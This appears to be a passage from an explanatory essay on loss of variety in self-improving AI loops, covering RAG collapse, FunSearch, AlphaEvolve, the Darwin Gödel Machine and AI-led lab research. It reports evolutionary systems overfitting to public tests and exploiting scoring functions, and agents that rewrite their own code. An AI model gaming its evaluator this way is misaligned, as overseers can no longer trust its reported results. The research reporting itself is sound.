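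Chen's small experiments are more informative about how to measure collapse. A language model retrained on its own random samples kept some variety of wording, but its perplexity rose sharply. When 10% of the data was real, both measures stayed good. An adversarial generator retrained for 60 generations on handwritten digits eventually produced blurs, though its training losses remained low. Only a separate classifier, which counted the digits it could recognise, revealed the problem.

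The reinforcement learning test is weaker evidence for a single theory. An agent moved along a line with a small reward peak at −2 and a higher one at 4. Without an entropy bonus it stayed at the lower peak, and with one it found the higher. This shows that exploration helps, but the agent got stuck because of the rewards, not because it had learned from a shrinking sample of its own output. Adversarial generators can also lose modes while still training on the full set of real images. A varied outside source may help in all these cases even though the causes differ.

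### Collapse without retraining

Web search can supply a model with new material only if the web contains things that the model did not write. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested what happens when it no longer does. They kept the model's weights fixed and studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and adds them to the model's prompt.

Each simulation began with real web pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited for a question. The model answered ten times from these pages. It then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round. There were three designs:

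- In Replace All, the new articles replaced every source in each round.
- In Replace One, a single new article replaced one original source per round.
- In Search, each new article joined a pool with the originals, and a search tool picked the most relevant passages.

Some questions asked for a comparison, such as the best Twitch streamers. Druck and Smith counted these as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same people or products. Others asked for advice, such as how to improve a personal brand. These counted as collapsed when a language model judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. The results for GPT-5.2 Chat, the version that ChatGPT used at the time, were:

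| Design | Comparison questions, first round | Last round | Advice questions, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Of all 1,528 simulations, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6% ended in collapse. About 8% met the definition of collapse before any new article appeared. In control runs without new articles, answers varied as usual and did not collapse.

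By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers to the Twitch question or none. One who had appeared in half the answers now appeared in all of them, and another who had appeared often was gone. Nine repeated runs ended with different sets of names, much as different modes survive in different runs of the toy model.

Chance does not fully explain the collapse. In Replace One, one new article was enough to collapse 23% of comparison questions by the second round, compared with 29% when all the sources were new. The models cited their own articles more often than the number of articles would predict, and Druck and Smith found that this preference remained after they controlled for quality.

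The simulations make collapse easier than it would be on the real web. Each new article answers the exact question the model will be asked again, and its author is told not to change the answer. No people or other models publish anything in the meantime. However, the web already holds a good deal of machine-written text. A detector classified 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as wholly or partly AI-generated, and 42.7% in June, although it could not identify which model had written them.

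This kind of collapse should be easier to reverse than collapse in the model's weights. The model can still give its earlier range of answers if it gets the original pages, so a developer could restore variety by changing what the search tool returns. This works only if someone has kept the original pages and the developer can tell them from pages the model wrote.

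## Systems that rewrite programs and conduct AI research

A self-improvement loop can also improve a program while leaving the model's weights unchanged. A language model proposes changes to the program, software runs and scores each new version, and later changes build on the stored results. The program may solve a mathematical problem, speed up the training of a model or control an AI agent.

In these loops, variety depends on the model's proposals and the collection of stored programs. Training can make a rare answer so unlikely that the model never gives it again, but a stored program disappears only if the software deletes it. Developers can therefore keep weak but unusual programs, much as AlphaStar's league kept old opponents.

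### One cycle of FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. One of its tasks was the cap set problem. This asks for the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. Fixed code builds the set one point at a time, always adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. FunSearch looks for a better function to assign the priorities. One cycle works like this:

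1. The software chooses the parents. Its database holds several separate populations of programs, called islands. It picks an island at random and then two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. A language model writes a new program. The prompt lists the two parent functions, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a third function with no code under it. The model fills in the code.
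3. The evaluator runs the new program and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards programs that fail, take too long or produce an invalid set.
4. The database stores the new program on the same island as its parents.

FunSearch repeats this about a million times. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

AlphaEvolve, its successor, uses the same basic cycle. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it can edit whole files instead of a single function and needs thousands of model samples instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, from 1969.

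### How islands and archives keep weaker programs

The simplest search would always edit the best program found so far. *RankEvolve* (2026) warns that such a search would quickly stall. Every new program would be a variation on one design, even if another design could eventually do better.

Islands reduce this risk because a design that takes over one population does not automatically take over the rest. In the toy model of retraining, a mode that starts at 10% has a 10% chance of being the one left. If ten isolated populations each start with that mode at 10%, it has a 65% chance of taking over at least one.

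Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This moves effort away from low-scoring programs, but it can also delete a design that would have scored well with more time.

Other systems copy programs between islands. By default, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 programs on five islands and copies the best ones to neighbouring islands every 25 rounds. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) never copies an island's best program, so that it stays unique to that island.

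FunSearch also protects variety within each island. It groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, then picks group i with a probability proportional to

exp(sᵢ/T)

where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a temperature. The size of the group does not matter, so a hundred rewrites of one method have no advantage over a single program with a different pattern of scores. T falls as programs accumulate and then returns to its starting value, so the search alternates between trying many groups and concentrating on the best. With two groups scoring 10 and 9, the software picks the better one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 99.3% of the time at T = 0.2.

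Another device is a grid archive called MAP-Elites. AlphaEvolve's database draws on it, although *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the AlphaEvolve paper gives few details. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, sorts programs by features such as their length and how much their text differs from other programs. Each cell of the grid keeps only its best program. For example, four programs might arrive in this order:

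| Program | Score | Cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Long, typical text | Enters an empty cell |
| B | 60 | Short, unusual text | Enters an empty cell |
| C | 85 | Long, typical text | Rejected, because A scores higher |
| D | 65 | Short, unusual text | Replaces B |

The archive keeps D, which scores 65, and rejects C, which scores 85, because C competes with a better program of the same type.

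How much this helps depends on which features define the cells. Length and text difference have the same weakness as R-Zero's repetition penalty, which the proposer could avoid by rewording a problem. Two versions of one algorithm can fill separate cells, and different algorithms of similar length may compete for the same cell. CodeEvolve lets users instead define the cells by how programs behave.

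Scoring programs on several measures may also help. Novikov and colleagues often got better results on the one measure they cared about when AlphaEvolve optimised others as well. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to differ in structure, which gives the model more varied examples to build on.

### What happens without them

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests of FunSearch with one component removed at a time. The task was to find a set of 3,003 vectors that mathematicians can use to build large cap sets. Each version had five runs:

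| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Full method | 2 |
| One parent program per prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island | 0 |
| No evolution (always the original prompt) | 0 |
| No fixed code around the evolving function | 0 |

Two successes with separate islands and none without them is weak evidence that islands help. If two of the ten runs across both versions would have succeeded regardless of islands, there would be a 22% chance that both used the full method. However, the full method also found larger sets on average than any other version. The one-island version still grouped programs by their scores, so it kept some protection against losing variety.

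Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that edited the same starting program every time. That version did much worse on both problems they tried, but it lost all accumulated progress as well as variety. They did not test the islands or the grid separately.

Later work does not clearly favour any one design. Assumpção and colleagues attribute CodeEvolve's results to its components working together. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) argues that no search system is best for every problem. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence from Gideoni et al. that simple baselines can match elaborate evolutionary systems.

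### Where the searches spend their effort

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four such systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming, with 100 rounds per run. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Some of this copying may be useful backtracking.

Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final best program. That program typically had only six generations of ancestors in mathematics and four in programming. Unsuccessful branches are a normal part of exploration, so these figures alone are not evidence of a collapse.

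The models mostly adjusted numerical settings, although using an outside library, making the code more efficient or redesigning the program was more likely to raise the score. This suggests that the searches included too few large changes. But the models may have attempted redesigns mainly when a redesign looked promising, in which case extra redesigns would succeed less often than the ones they tried.

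Any fault in the evaluator also affects which programs an archive keeps. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the competitive programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, in which a second agent rejects programs that exploit the scoring function.

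### A coding agent that edits itself

Unlike FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which improve programs for other tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with tests on programming tasks.

The system is a coding agent, a language model plus the code that gives it instructions and tools. It may rewrite any of that code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but it may not change the model's weights, the rules of the archive or how the software chooses parents.

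In each round, the software picks an agent from the archive, and a separate model reads logs of its failed tasks and suggests an improvement. The agent then makes the change in a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

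where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine such children has a weight of 0.050. One that solves only 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so it is almost as likely to become a parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added tools for viewing and editing parts of files, and had started trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt.

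Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task sample:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |

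The run without an archive made almost no progress, but it could neither undo a bad edit nor build on weaker agents. The version that always edits the best agent can do only the first. It still scored about 17 points higher than the run without an archive on SWE-bench and 16 points higher on Polyglot, while the full system scored 27 and 24 points higher. Most of the archive's benefit therefore seems to come from being able to undo bad edits. Keeping variety seems to add a smaller gain, equal to four tasks out of 50 on Polyglot.

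In the SWE-bench run, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but later agents on the same branch outperformed all their predecessors. A system that kept only improvements would have deleted both lower-scoring agents.

Some of these dips may be measurement error. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, its score on a 60-task test has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a change that improves the agent can still lower its score. Keeping low scorers also helps here, because a good agent is not discarded after one unlucky test.

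The gains did not always carry over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which the system had developed using o3-mini for the tests, gained only about one point with each of two Claude models. Some of its changes may have suited o3-mini in particular.

### Successors in 2026

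An agent's own score does not show how good its descendants will be. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore guides its search with a measure of whole clades, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. A weak agent with promising descendants can then rank above a strong one whose descendants have stopped improving.

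Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let agents rewrite the procedure that generates improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. They tested this on two tasks outside ordinary programming. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. The scores are medians of five runs, with 95% intervals:

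| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The paper-decision scores exaggerate the improvement. The first agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format, and random guesses in that format would average 0.5. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, removing the archive also left no earlier version to return to, since each new agent replaced its predecessor. *Hyperagents* does not report a version that always edits the best agent, so it cannot show how much the archive's variety contributed.

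The robot task is a clearer example of a search settling on one strategy. In the final test, agents had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Agents from the full system almost always wrote rewards that made it jump. Agents from a hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. Both systems kept an archive, so an archive alone does not prevent a search from settling on the poorer strategy.

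In the main experiments, the evaluation and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues let agents change parent selection only in preliminary tests. A system that could rewrite the selection rules could remove the protection they give weaker agents. The researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

### Variety of research ideas

AI research also needs ideas to test. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model write 4,000 ideas on each of several topics. After software removed near-duplicates, only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, remained. Human experts still rated the model's ideas as more novel, on average, than ideas by other experts, but they judged ideas one at a time, so their ratings could not reflect the repetition.

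That experiment used a 2024 model, but variety still affected results in later work. Audran-Reiss and colleagues, in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025), studied agents on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Agents that tried more varied ideas tended to score higher. Better models might simply have more ideas, so the researchers also changed the variety of the agents' ideas directly, and found that more variety led to better results.

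Similarly, Pelleriti and colleagues found in 2026 that the most frequent edits in their runs were not the most useful ones. These experiments show that current models can repeat themselves and that this can hurt their results. However, none of them retrained a model on its own research, so they did not test whether the repetition grows from one generation of models to the next.

Using several models may widen the range of ideas, and CodeEvolve can choose among models at each step. But the benefit may be limited because models from different makers often give similar answers to open-ended questions.

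### How much research AI does inside laboratories

AI systems already help to develop their successors. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, found a way to speed up a calculation used in training Gemini, and this cut total training time by 1%. It would take 69 improvements of that size to halve the training time.

More recent figures cover a much wider range of work. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may share Claude's blind spots.

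OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks of this length that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models.

People still choose most of the research directions. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an Anthropic essay that describes choosing research problems as the remaining bottleneck, even though Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. They argue that better evaluators would solve only part of this problem, because someone must first decide what is worth evaluating. AlphaEvolve's users face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many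 months working out which goals and constraints would lead the system to valid solutions.

The people who direct current laboratory research bring in ideas from outside the loop, so that research is a poor test of what a closed loop would do. Neither company's figure measures variety, so we couldn't tell from them whether agents were trying fewer kinds of experiment.

### The mathematical record

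Recent results in mathematics are strong evidence that training leaves models broad enough to make new discoveries. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

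The post found no sign that AI systems succeeded mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can require less insight than a proof and so might suit narrow models. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Developers train the leading models largely by reinforcement learning, so any loss of variety from this training has not prevented major discoveries. These discoveries count against a strong reading of Yue and colleagues' conclusion, in which such training could only help models solve problems already within easy reach. They do not settle whether the training created the ability, because the post includes no test of the base models on the same problems.

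Making many attempts may also compensate for lost variety. If a model finds a proof in one attempt out of 10,000, it has an 86% chance of finding one within 20,000 attempts, and a proof checker can pick it out. If training lowers the success rate to one in 100 million, that chance falls to 0.02%. Narrowing therefore does little harm until it makes a useful method too rare to find with the available computing power.

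The record is weaker evidence about repeated self-training, because it does not show how much the models had learned from earlier models' output, or over how many rounds. "Proof" and "counterexample" are also very broad categories, and proofs of many different theorems could depend on the same few techniques. Any lost methods might matter most for the problems that remain open. A more direct test would be to train several generations of models on their predecessors' proofs, then count the remaining problems each generation solves and the distinct methods in its proofs.
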